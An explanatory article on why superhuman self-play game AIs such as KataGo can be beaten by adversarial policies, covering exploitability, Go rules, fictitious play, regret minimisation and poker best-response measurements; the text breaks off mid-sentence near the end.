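# Exploitable weaknesses in superhuman game-playing AI trained by self-play

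## Self-play, playing strength and exploitability

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against current or past copies of itself. It needs only the rules and a great deal of computing power, not human games to learn from. Since the late 2010s, it has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, two-player poker and several other games.

A game-playing AI can beat the best humans and still be easy to beat. The best-studied example is KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played an official match against it. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), Shin started each game with a two-stone handicap (extra stones on the board before play begins) and had more thinking time, because humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에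 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin won 2–1 with that help.

Three years earlier, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had presented an opponent that needs no handicap. They trained an adversary, a program built to beat one fixed program (the victim) rather than to play well in general. KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings far above human strength. Yet the adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to a novice. FAR AI's *Human games* includes records of two games that Tony Wang, a novice at Go who helped build the adversary, won against it by 65.5 and 36.5 points.

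### How a program learns from its own games

KataGo extends a design that DeepMind published as AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe its two components, a neural network and a search. The network takes a board position *s* and produces two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and *v* is a single number that estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. People often speak of a policy network and a value network, and the names are convenient, but in AlphaZero and KataGo these are two outputs of one network that share most of its layers. (A policy, in general, is a complete rule for choosing moves, possibly at random, in every situation of a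 game.)

The policy network can play without search, and Wang and colleagues put KataGo's at about the level of a weak professional. Tree search makes the program stronger than humans. Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. It starts from the current board position and follows the tree, picking a move for each side in turn, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that new position, and the program updates the averages along the path that led there. The number of positions the program examines this way before a move is called its number of visits. When the visits run out, the program chooses its move based on how many visits each candidate received.

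At each step of the walk where it is the program's own turn, it picks the move *c* with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, p(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}$$

The first term is the average value of everything searched so far after move *c*. The second is an exploration bonus that grows with *p(c)*, the probability the policy network gives the move, and shrinks with *n(c)*, the number of positions already searched beneath it. *N* is the size of the tree from that point down, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the program subtracts the bonus and picks the move with the lowest result.

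The search depends heavily on the network to decide which moves to examine. With α = 1 and a tree of 1,601 positions, a favourite move with a probability of 50% and 800 positions beneath it has a bonus of 0.025, while an unexplored move with a probability of 0.1% has a bonus of 0.04. This difference is small, so the search will examine the unexplored move only if the two moves' value estimates are already close. If the network rates an unexplored move at one in a million, its bonus reaches 0.04 only after 1.6 billion visits. Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but a move to which the network gives a very low probability can stay unexamined for a very long time.

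Training then runs in a loop:

1. The network starts with random weights, so the first games are close to random play.
2. The program plays both sides of a game. On every turn it runs the search, which returns a distribution **π**, roughly the share of visits that each move received, and it draws its move from **π**.
3. When the game ends, the rules give a result *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
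4. For positions from these games, training adjusts the weights so that *v* moves towards *z* and **p** moves towards **π**.
5. The program plays its next games with the updated network.

The fourth step consists of reducing a single quantity, the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search produced, and the third keeps the weights small. The result of a game therefore trains the value network directly and the policy network indirectly. Results shape the value estimates, which guide later searches, and the policy network learns to imitate those searches.

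In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says the self-play loop makes progress because the network plays better with search than without it. The network therefore always has a somewhat stronger player to copy, and each improvement in the network improves the search in turn. Wu also says that a game yields plenty of information about which moves worked but only one final result, so the network learns to predict results more slowly than it learns to choose moves, and from noisier data. KataGo compensates by playing more games and sampling fewer turns from each for move training. It also has extra outputs used only to speed up learning, such as a forecast of which player will own each point of the board.

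Self-play works very well across different games. Silver and colleagues' chess program overtook Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips, and lost none of the 100 games in their match. The same design also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that each game needed its own network and that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked was trained on about 57 million self-play games.

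KataGo played both sides in all of those games. Wu named it after kata, the martial-arts forms that a student practises without an opponent. A kind of position that neither side aims for will hardly appear in the training data, even over millions of games. Wu gives this as part of the reason for the cyclic attack, in which the adversary leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. On the other hand, a self-play opponent is always trying to win, so any weakness that is easy to find should lead to losses during training, and the training should then remove it. Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to be an unusually hard target for this reason.

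### What exploitability measures

In game theory, exploitability measures how badly a policy can lose. The definitions here follow *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) and apply to two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

Write *v*(π, σ) for the average result that policy π obtains against policy σ. (π now stands for a whole policy, not for the visit shares of one search.) The best response to π, written *b*(π), is the policy that scores highest against π, and so holds π to its lowest result. The game value *v*\* is the result when both sides play perfectly:

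$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} v(\pi,\sigma)$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium policy gets at least the game value on average, whoever sits opposite. The exploitability of any policy is its distance from that guarantee:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

When a game's two sides differ, as Black and White do in Go, Timbers and colleagues average this shortfall over both sides.

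In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0. The table shows the average score of three policies against each pure reply.

| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half rock, a quarter paper, a quarter scissors | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

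The second policy leans towards rock. The best response to it is to play paper every time, which wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest. The exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 per round. The even mixture is the equilibrium policy, and on average it ties with every opponent. Timbers and colleagues note that this includes a player who always chooses rock, whose weakness is obvious. Low exploitability limits a policy's worst-case losses but does not mean that it will profit from opponents' mistakes.

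### Why a strong player can still be exploitable

The usual measures of strength come from matches. The Elo system condenses match results into one number per player, such that a difference of *d* points predicts an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

for the higher-rated side. Equal ratings predict 50%, and a lead of 400 points predicts about 91%. On a scale where the top human stood at 3,845, Wang and colleagues estimated the KataGo network of 2022 at roughly 2,740 without search, 3,060 with 8 visits and 4,500 with 512.

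These estimates assume, as Wang and colleagues state, that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This holds well enough among ordinary players for ratings to be useful, but it fails for the adversary. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which by the Elo formula would place it about 620 points above KataGo, at more than 5,100. Yet a novice beats the adversary comfortably. No single rating can represent both results, because the wins form a circle, a pattern called non-transitivity.

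A rating averages a player's results over the opponents it has faced, while exploitability depends only on how it would do against a best response, the opponent that would beat it by the most. The player may never have faced that opponent, and even a near-perfect opponent may expose only part of its weakness. In a toy version of poker, Timbers and colleagues matched a weak learned program against one very close to equilibrium, and the stronger program won only 30% of what a best response would have won.

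In chess and Go, exploitability can't replace ratings because it can fail to distinguish a superb program from a terrible one. Suppose that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, and that a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If a superb program always answers the same moves in the same way and has a single losing line, its best response plays that line every time. The program's worst-case result is therefore 0, and its exploitability is 0.5, the highest possible for a chess program. A program that resigns on the first move has the same worst-case result and the same exploitability. Timbers and colleagues, who give this example, conclude that the two programs differ in how hard it is to learn to beat them, which seems right.

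Computing exact exploitability is infeasible in these games. It requires a pass through the whole game tree, which is barely feasible for the smallest form of poker that professionals play, and Go has around 10^170 positions. Researchers can instead train an attacker and measure how well it scores. The attacker's result is a lower bound on exploitability, since the true best response does at least as well.

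Nobody can compute perfect play in Go, so, as Wang and colleagues say, KataGo was bound to have weaknesses. They therefore judged their attack by its win rate and by the computing power it needed in training and during play. They also required non-transitivity. Otherwise, training a better Go program for longer would count as an attack, though it would reveal nothing about KataGo in particular. Their strongest adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. That figure is an upper bound on what a successful attack requires, since someone may find one that needs less. It also depends on the attacker's access to the victim. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. A failed attack proves rather little, since the attacker's method may be at fault.

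### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group, whatever its size, and removes it from the board.

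A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it against correct defence. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but cannot, because a stone placed in either one would have no liberties and capture nothing. A group is dead if its owner cannot save it, even if its stones are still on the board. Much of the skill in Go lies in seeing, many moves ahead, which groups are alive and which are dead.

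A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts its stones and the empty points it surrounds. White also receives fixed compensation for moving second, which is 6.5 points in Wang and colleagues' games; the half point prevents draws. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, while computer rules score the board automatically. Wang and colleagues' version removes only stones trapped inside completely safe enemy groups. Other dead stones stay on the board and can prevent the opponent from scoring territory that a human referee would award. A program that passes too early can therefore lose a game it would have won under human scoring.

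In Go, a player may not recreate an earlier board position. Without this rule, two players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. In that situation, called a ko, the player who has just lost a stone must play elsewhere before recapturing, usually by making a threat that the opponent has to answer. Rule sets differ on which earlier positions the ban covers.

### Coherence, and what the evidence has to settle

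An agent is coherent if it chooses as if from one consistent set of beliefs and preferences. A textbook example of incoherence is a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a small fee for each swap. A trader can move this person from A to C to B and back to A, collecting a fee each time. An incoherence like this is exploitable because an opponent can reliably profit from it.

Many inconsistencies are harmless. KataGo's network can give different move probabilities for a position and its mirror image, even though the two are equivalent under the rules of Go. KataGo reduces these differences by averaging the network's outputs over rotated and reflected boards. A small difference of this kind matters in play only if an opponent can use it to gain points.

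An exploitable policy can still be coherent. Someone who always plays rock because they firmly expect scissors has consistent beliefs and preferences, but the belief is false, and an opponent who plays paper wins every round. So when a Go program loses to an adversary, the loss alone does not show whether the program evaluated the position consistently but wrongly or whether its evaluations contradicted each other from one move to the next.

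Self-play already trains a program against an opponent that tries to win, and developers can add training against purpose-built adversaries. If the added training removes exploitable incoherence, a new adversary should need far more computing power to beat the retrained program, and the program's judgements of related positions should be consistent. If the old adversary starts winning again after a modest amount of further training of its own, the program has learned to counter one attack but still has the underlying fault.

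## What theory guarantees about self-play

As Wang and colleagues point out, mathematicians have proved that idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, where exploitability is zero. This gives a further reason to expect self-play to leave nothing to exploit. However, KataGo's training only resembles these idealised forms and differs from them in important ways.

### Fictitious play

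George Brown proposed fictitious play, the oldest of these methods, around 1950. In every round, each player counts how often the opponent has made each move so far, treats those frequencies as the opponent's policy, and plays the best response to it. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the move frequencies approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Berger, in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, notes that Brown's process differs from the modern one in the order in which the players update, but Robinson's proof covers both simultaneous and alternating updates.

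Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players both open with rock and, when two moves look equally good, repeat their last move. They always choose the same move because they have the same history. After round 1 the record contains only rock, so both play paper. After round 4 it contains one rock and three papers. Scissors would have scored +2 against that record and paper +1, so both switch to scissors. They play scissors for six rounds, then rock for nine, paper for 12, and so on, with each run three rounds longer than the one before. The table gives the record at the end of several runs.

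| Rounds played | Run just ended | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 papers | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 19 | 9 rocks | 52.6% | 15.8% | 31.6% | 0.21 |
| 64 | 18 rocks | 43.8% | 23.4% | 32.8% | 0.11 |
| 1,999 | 108 rocks | 35.2% | 31.5% | 33.3% | 0.019 |
| 201,484 | 1,098 rocks | 33.5% | 33.2% | 33.3% | 0.0018 |

The average policy approaches playing rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each. Between the last two rows, about 100 times as many rounds cut its exploitability by a factor of ten, consistent with a square-root law. The current policy never improves, and its exploitability is still 1, as it was in round 1. In round 201,485, both players begin a run of 1,101 papers, and an opponent who played scissors would win every round of it.

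The tie-breaking rule affects how fast the average converges. If the players switch moves at every tie, the runs settle at three rounds each and the average converges faster, although the players keep cycling. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that when both players start alike, the exploitability of the average shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T* after *T* rounds under any tie-breaking rule. Their proof covers rock-paper-scissors and a family of larger games built on the same pattern.

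In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured, wrongly, that fictitious play achieves this rate in every zero-sum game. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), found games where it is much slower, but only if ties are broken in the least helpful way. Yuanhao Wang, in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025), then built a game with ten moves per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the rate is only *t*^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026), constructed, for every whole number *k* from 2 upwards, a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 moves per player and a rate of *t*^(−1/*k*). Convergence can therefore be certain but too slow to be useful. For *k* = 8, where each player has 76 moves, cutting the distance to equilibrium by a factor of ten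 eventually takes about 100 million times as many rounds.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Regret matching, a second method, has a better guarantee. A player's regret for a move is how much more the player would have scored by making that move in every past round. The player chooses among the moves with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. If no move has positive regret, the player chooses among all moves with equal probability.

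Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors player 1 starts by playing each move with probability one third, while player 2 plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. In round 1, paper would have earned player 1 an average of 0.25 points, rock 0 and scissors −0.25, so player 1 switches to paper. No move would have earned player 2 more against player 1's even mixture, so player 2 switches to one third each. In round 2, scissors would have done better against player 1's paper, so player 2 plays scissors in round 3 and beats paper again played by player 1. Rock would have scored 2 points more than paper for player 1 in round 3, and scissors 1 point more. Player 1's total regrets are now 2 for rock, 0.25 for paper and 0.75 for scissors, so in round 4 player 1 plays them in proportion, with probabilities of 67%, 8% and 25%.

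Poker has many decisions per game, and players cannot see each other's cards. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, extended the method to such games as counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). It keeps separate regrets for every information set, which is a group of situations that the player to move cannot tell apart, such as all deals in which the player holds the same two cards and has seen the same bets. After *T* rounds the regret for move *a* at information set *I* is

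$$R_T(I,a)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t(I)\,\bigl[u_t(I,a)-u_t(I)\bigr]$$

Here *u_t*(*I*, *a*) is the player's expected result from *I* on making move *a* there and otherwise following the policies of round *t*, and *u_t*(*I*) is the expected result on following those policies at *I* as well. The weight *w_t*(*I*) is the probability that chance and the opponent's moves would lead to *I* if the player did everything possible to get there. The next policy follows the rule from the example, with *R*⁺ meaning the regret if it is positive and zero otherwise:

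$$\pi_{T+1}(I,a)=\frac{R_T^{+}(I,a)}{\sum_b R_T^{+}(I,b)}$$

As in fictitious play, the guarantee applies to an average over all rounds. The average at *I* gives more weight to rounds in which the player's own policy was more likely to reach *I*. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that each player's overall regret per round is at most

$$\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal{I}|\,\sqrt{A}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where Δ is the gap between the best and worst possible results, |𝓘| is the player's number of information sets, and *A* is the largest number of moves available at any of them. If both players' regrets are below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average policies, so their exploitability is at most 2ε. Four times as many rounds halve the bound. This rate holds in every finite two-player zero-sum game whose players remember what they have seen and done, which is more than anyone can say for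 fictitious play.

Zinkevich and colleagues tested counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) on a simplified form of two-player limit hold'em, a kind of poker with fixed bet sizes. They grouped similar hands together, which left about 1.65 × 10¹² game states. Against its best response, the average policy lost less than 13 thousandths of a small bet per hand after 200 million rounds and 2.2 thousandths after two billion. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. These results apply only to the simplified game. An opponent in real poker can use differences between hands that the grouping ignores, and the proof doesn't limit how much such an opponent could win. A later variant of CFR played a key role in solving full limit hold'em.

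### Where AlphaZero-style training departs from the proofs

Both guarantees require a two-player zero-sum game. Schmid (2021) explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that with three or more players, an equilibrium is harder to compute and no longer protects the player who follows it. Go is a two-player zero-sum game. It also has no hidden information, so at least one optimal policy always makes the same move in the same position, and a Go program does not need to randomise as a rock-paper-scissors player does.

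Both methods also need to account for every relevant situation. In CFR, the weight *w_t*(*I*) leaves out the player's own probability of reaching *I*, so the method evaluates lines of play that the player currently avoids. If one player's policy is bad in some remote part of the game, the other player's regret for staying away grows until that player goes there. The first player then accumulates regrets that correct the bad policy. AlphaZero-style training has no comparable mechanism and learns from the positions that come up in its own games, with help from the positions its search examines. Even KataGo's millions of training games cover only a tiny fraction of the positions possible in Go.

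The third requirement is averaging or regularisation, which here means a penalty that stops the policy from jumping straight to whatever currently looks best. AlphaZero-style training keeps the latest network and discards the rest. Its loss includes a term that keeps the network's weights small, but the proofs rely on a different kind of regularisation, since a network with small weights can still change its policy abruptly. Some regularisation isn't always enough either. Lazarsfeld and colleagues recount an earlier result that a broad family of learning methods with fixed step sizes drifts away from equilibria in which players randomise over all their moves, even though the average policy may still converge. This probably matters less in Go than in poker, because an optimal Go policy need not randomise. But the policies that arise during training are far from optimal, and nothing in the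 method prevents them from cycling.

Finally, the proofs assume that values are exact or have a known limit on their error. A rock-paper-scissors player can read the value of each reply off the payoff table, but a Go program relies on estimates from its value network, whose error has no known limit on positions unlike those in its training data.

### The coverage gap

The lack of coverage is probably the most serious of these departures for Go. Suppose two copies of a rock-paper-scissors program have only ever encountered rock and paper. Paper beats rock, so both learn to play paper every time, and every game after that is a tie. This policy is an equilibrium of the game without scissors, but in the full game an opponent who plays scissors beats it every round. Neither copy ever plays scissors, so training never includes the losses that would correct the policy.

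Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that a player who seems worse than all the others may belong to a cycle we have only partly seen, and that no amount of data about the known players can rule this out without further assumptions about the game. They compare the problem to exploration in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), where a learner cannot know the rewards of actions it has never tried.

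In Go the rules allow every move, so the copies could in principle find the missing one, but a game's result corrects a misjudgement only if one of them plays well enough to exploit it. Suppose the network evaluates a certain type of position as won for Black, but White can actually capture a large Black group. The copy playing White uses the same network, so it avoids these positions because it evaluates them as lost. If one arises anyway, the network gives the moves needed for the capture a low probability, and the search rarely examines them. White then misses the capture, Black wins, and the training data contain another game that supports the wrong evaluation.

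Random move choices help self-play expose mistakes somewhat, because the program sometimes tries moves it rates as inferior. They help much less when punishing a mistake takes a long plan. If the plan needs ten unusual moves and the program plays each with a probability of 1%, the whole sequence occurs on average once in 10^20 attempts.

Self-play still removes many mistakes. FAR AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes it as a curriculum in which the opponent improves along with the learner, so the challenge is never far too easy or far too hard. Balduzzi and colleagues give a technical reason why this matters. Against a much weaker opponent, a program already wins nearly every game, and small changes to its weights barely change the result, so it has little to learn from. But self-play removes only the mistakes that similar players can punish.

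### Do cycles disappear at the top?

Whether this leaves a superhuman program exploitable depends partly on the game. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that one can split any symmetric zero-sum contest between programs into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part each program has a rating *f*, and the expected result of *v* against *w* is simply

$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)$$

In a purely transitive game, a program that beats its predecessor is better against everyone, and self-play works. In the cyclic part, each program's wins over some opponents balance its losses to others. Their simplest example is the disc game, in which each player picks a point on a disc and

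$$\phi(v,w)=v_1w_2-v_2w_1$$

The best response to any point on the rim is the point a quarter-turn clockwise from it. A program that trains by self-play and always moves to the best response therefore returns to its starting point after four steps, even though each version beats the one before it. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that a player that beats the latest version also beats all the others. In their experiments with Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide limited resources between several battlefields, methods that trained against a population of past players did far better than self-play.

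Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles become rarer as players improve. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling at that level. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose on purpose, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

Czarnecki and colleagues showed that the middle can be extremely wide by proving that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies. In the proof, each player has half the board to itself and uses the order and placement of its stones as a code to identify its policy. Both players then look up the winner in a fixed table, and the other player eventually loses, if necessary by resigning. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous cycle. A player trying to win would not play like this,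 so they place these policies well below the top.

The evidence for the narrow upper part comes from experiments. The researchers took around 1,000 players per game, mostly tree-search programs with different search depths and random seeds, along with some that tried to lose. They had the players compete against each other and sorted them into clusters. The first cluster contains the players that an equilibrium among all of them would use, the second contains those that an equilibrium among the remaining players would use, and so on. A large cluster means that many styles at the same level counter one another. In ordinary games, the largest clusters were in the middle of the skill range. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in data from Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

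The shape affects how many opponents a program needs in training. In an idealised game with strict skill levels, Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a program keeps improving if it must always beat every member of a population at least as large as the number of strategies at the relevant level. Near the top, a few opponents may be enough. A Go program that is already strong because of its search would then start above most of the cycles, and ordinary self-play could be enough to bring it to the top.

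On Balduzzi and colleagues' account, a superhuman program that beats its own past versions may still lose to a weak but unusual player. If the spinning top is narrow at superhuman strength, such a player should be very rare, and whoever beats the program should normally be strong against others too. The Go adversary contradicts the latter prediction, because it beats KataGo but loses to novices.

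The spinning-top picture could still be right about play close to perfection, where it is almost a truism, because in a game like Go nobody can beat a perfect player who takes both sides in turn. But it is doubtful to assume that superhuman programs are already close to perfect, since "superhuman" only compares them with people, who may be a long way from perfect play. The experiments don't show how close the programs are. The Go experiment used a 3 × 3 board, and even there the strongest players formed clusters with more than one member. Tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 distinct policies, so a sample of 1,000 players is tiny, and none of the sampled players had trained to beat one particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that people had found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and warn that training players to beat a given opponent can produce ones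 that do so but are very weak.

### A guarantee for a program with search and learning

Researchers have managed to extend the guarantees to a program that resembles AlphaZero. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, combine a neural network, self-play and a search based on CFR in a single algorithm that plays chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive. Before each decision the algorithm builds a partial game tree, runs CFR on it, and uses the network to estimate values at the edge of the tree. Each new search is constrained to stay consistent with the previous one, so that the program doesn't combine halves of two different equilibria. If it searches once at the start and *D* more times during the game, the exploitability of its play is at most

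$$(5D+2)\left(F\epsilon+N\,U\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}\right)$$

*T* is the number of CFR rounds per search, and *A* is the largest number of moves in any situation. *F* is an upper bound on the number of places where the tree stops and the network takes over, and *N* is an upper bound on the number of information sets inside the tree. *U* is the largest difference in value between any two policies, and ε is the network's error. More search increases *T*, which shrinks the second term, and better training reduces ε, which shrinks the first. If the network's values were perfect, only the second term would remain, and it goes to zero as *T* grows.

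The theorem assumes that the search never removes a situation from its tree and that the error stays within ε wherever the search uses the network. The second assumption is hard to meet, because an adversary will look for the positions where the network is worst. The bound also becomes loose in long games. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, then with 100 searches after the first and 1,000 places where the tree stops, ε would have to be below about two in a million just to bring the first term under 1. Schmid and colleagues prove that their training eventually finds the correct values, but only if the program can memorise an exponentially large number of situations. With a real network, they say, success depends on how well the network can represent and learn the values.

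Schmid and colleagues tested the prediction in two games small enough to compute exploitability exactly: Leduc poker, a miniature benchmark version of poker, and Scotland Yard on a small map. The program has no single fixed policy to measure, because the result of a search can depend on chance and on earlier searches. They therefore ran the search at every public situation in the game, combined the results into a complete policy, and repeated this with 50 random seeds. Exploitability fell quickly as the network trained, and fell further with more search. They also ran standard reinforcement-learning algorithms in self-play, and these did not converge in the same way.

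This supports the theorem where its conditions hold, but it doesn't apply to Go. Schmid and colleagues' guarantee for a limited amount of search requires the search to add all the moves to its tree, but to save computing power in games without hidden information, they let it add only one at a time. Their Go program therefore has a guarantee only in the limit of unlimited search. It is also much weaker than AlphaZero. With 16,000 simulations per move, it won two of 400 games against a version of AlphaZero using 8,000.

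## Measuring how much poker programs can lose

Schmid and colleagues could check their theorem only in two very small games, but researchers have measured exploitability in much larger poker games. They have exact values for two-player limit hold'em, which professionals play for money, and lower bounds for no-limit hold'em, which is far larger.

Poker suits this kind of measurement partly because players win or lose varying amounts of money, so exploitability comes in degrees. A rare mistake costs little on average, unlike the single losing line in the chess example. Hands are also short, and each one starts afresh. Players cannot see each other's cards, but a computer can keep track of all 1,326 possible two-card hands.

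In two-player Texas hold'em, both players put forced bets into the pot before they see any cards. The dealer's forced bet, called the small blind, is half the size of the opponent's, called the big blind. They swap roles after every hand. Each player receives two private cards, and five public cards follow, with three on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. There are four rounds of betting, one before the flop and one each after the flop, turn and river. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. Calling when there is nothing to match is a check. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins the pot. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, while in no-limit hold'em players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Betting all of them is called going all in.

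A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind as dealer and a full big blind otherwise. The average loss is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 big blinds per hand, or 750 thousandths of a big blind (750 mbb/g). A program whose exploitability is higher than this would do better to fold every hand against the opponent that best exploits it. By comparison, professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb/g from weaker players.

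### Exact measurement in limit hold'em

A conventional best-response calculation visits every state of the game once. Limit hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 states, so the calculation would take ten years at three billion states per second. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) reduced the time to about a day.

Their calculation works backwards from the end of the hand. For each way a hand can end, it finds the probability that the program would have got there with each of its possible private hands. This gives the expected winnings for every hand that the responder could hold. At each earlier decision, the responder takes the action with the highest expected winnings. Nobody knew the exact value of limit hold'em, but the dealer's advantage cancels out when the players swap seats, so the calculation does not need it:

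$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\frac{B_{\text{dealer}}(\pi)+B_{\text{other}}(\pi)}{2}$$

A best response wins *B*_dealer per hand when the program is the dealer and *B*_other per hand when the program sits in the other seat.

Johanson and colleagues saved time in four ways:

1. They followed the tree of public events (bets and face-up cards) and handled all the private hands together. The program cannot see the responder's cards, so its probabilities are the same whichever hand the responder holds, and the calculation needs to look them up only once. They estimate that this made it about 110 times faster.
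2. At the end of a hand, they sorted the private hands by strength and kept running totals of the weaker and stronger ones, instead of comparing every pair. This made the comparison 7.7 times faster.
3. They treated situations that differ only in the names of the suits as one, which made the tree 21.5 times smaller.
4. They divided the remaining work into 24,570 independent parts and shared them among 72 processors.

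They then measured seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition and found exploitabilities from 135 to 422 mbb/g. Match results had given little indication of this range. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, had an exploitability of 300 mbb/g. Hyperborean, from the University of Alberta, lost to Rockhopper by only 3 mbb/g, but its exploitability was less than half of Rockhopper's. PULPO won the competition's other event, which rewarded programs for winning as much as possible from the whole field, despite an exploitability of 399 mbb/g.

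Computing a best response requires complete knowledge of the program's policy. Johanson and colleagues doubt that an opponent without this knowledge could win even 135 mbb/g from Hyperborean. Their caveat is fair and applies to nearly every figure in this section.

Most of these programs used a technique called abstraction. They computed a near-equilibrium for a simplified game that grouped similar hands together, as Zinkevich and colleagues did when they tested CFR, and then used that solution in real limit hold'em.

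As CFR ran longer, exploitability in the simplified game kept falling, which the theorem guarantees, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Johanson and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting, in which a program keeps improving at its training task while getting worse at the task it is meant for.

Johanson and colleagues found another oddity in Polaris, an Alberta program that narrowly beat professionals at limit hold'em in 2008. Polaris could choose between several policies. One, a near-equilibrium of its simplified game, had an exploitability of 235 mbb/g in the real game. For another, the developers had increased the winner's payoff by 7%, which made its training game even less like real poker. Yet its exploitability was slightly lower, at 227 mbb/g. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs hid some of the errors caused by the grouping.

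In limit hold'em, exploitability fell steadily as more groups made the simplified game larger, with each of four grouping methods. Researchers had earlier found cases in toy games where a finer grouping made the resulting policy much more exploitable.

### Solving the whole game

The obvious remedy was to solve the full game instead of a simplified version. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program Cepheus did this, with a solution first announced in 2015. The game has about 3.2 × 10^14 information sets, or 1.4 × 10^13 after removing symmetries, which was about a thousand times more than anyone had solved before.

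They used a variant of CFR called CFR+. In ordinary CFR, a move that has done badly builds up a large negative regret, and the player will not try it again until later gains cancel it out. CFR+ never lets a regret fall below zero, so the player returns to a move as soon as it proves useful. CFR+ also updates the entire game tree in every round, while most versions of CFR sample parts of it.

CFR's guarantee applies to the average policy, but here the current policy also approached zero exploitability. The average was worse, so Bowling and colleagues used the current policy instead. They could do this safely because they measured its exploitability directly. It was 0.986 mbb/g after 1,579 rounds, which took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

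They call the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish this policy from a perfect one. Suppose that someone plays the best response without error for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. This comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so the threshold at 95% confidence is

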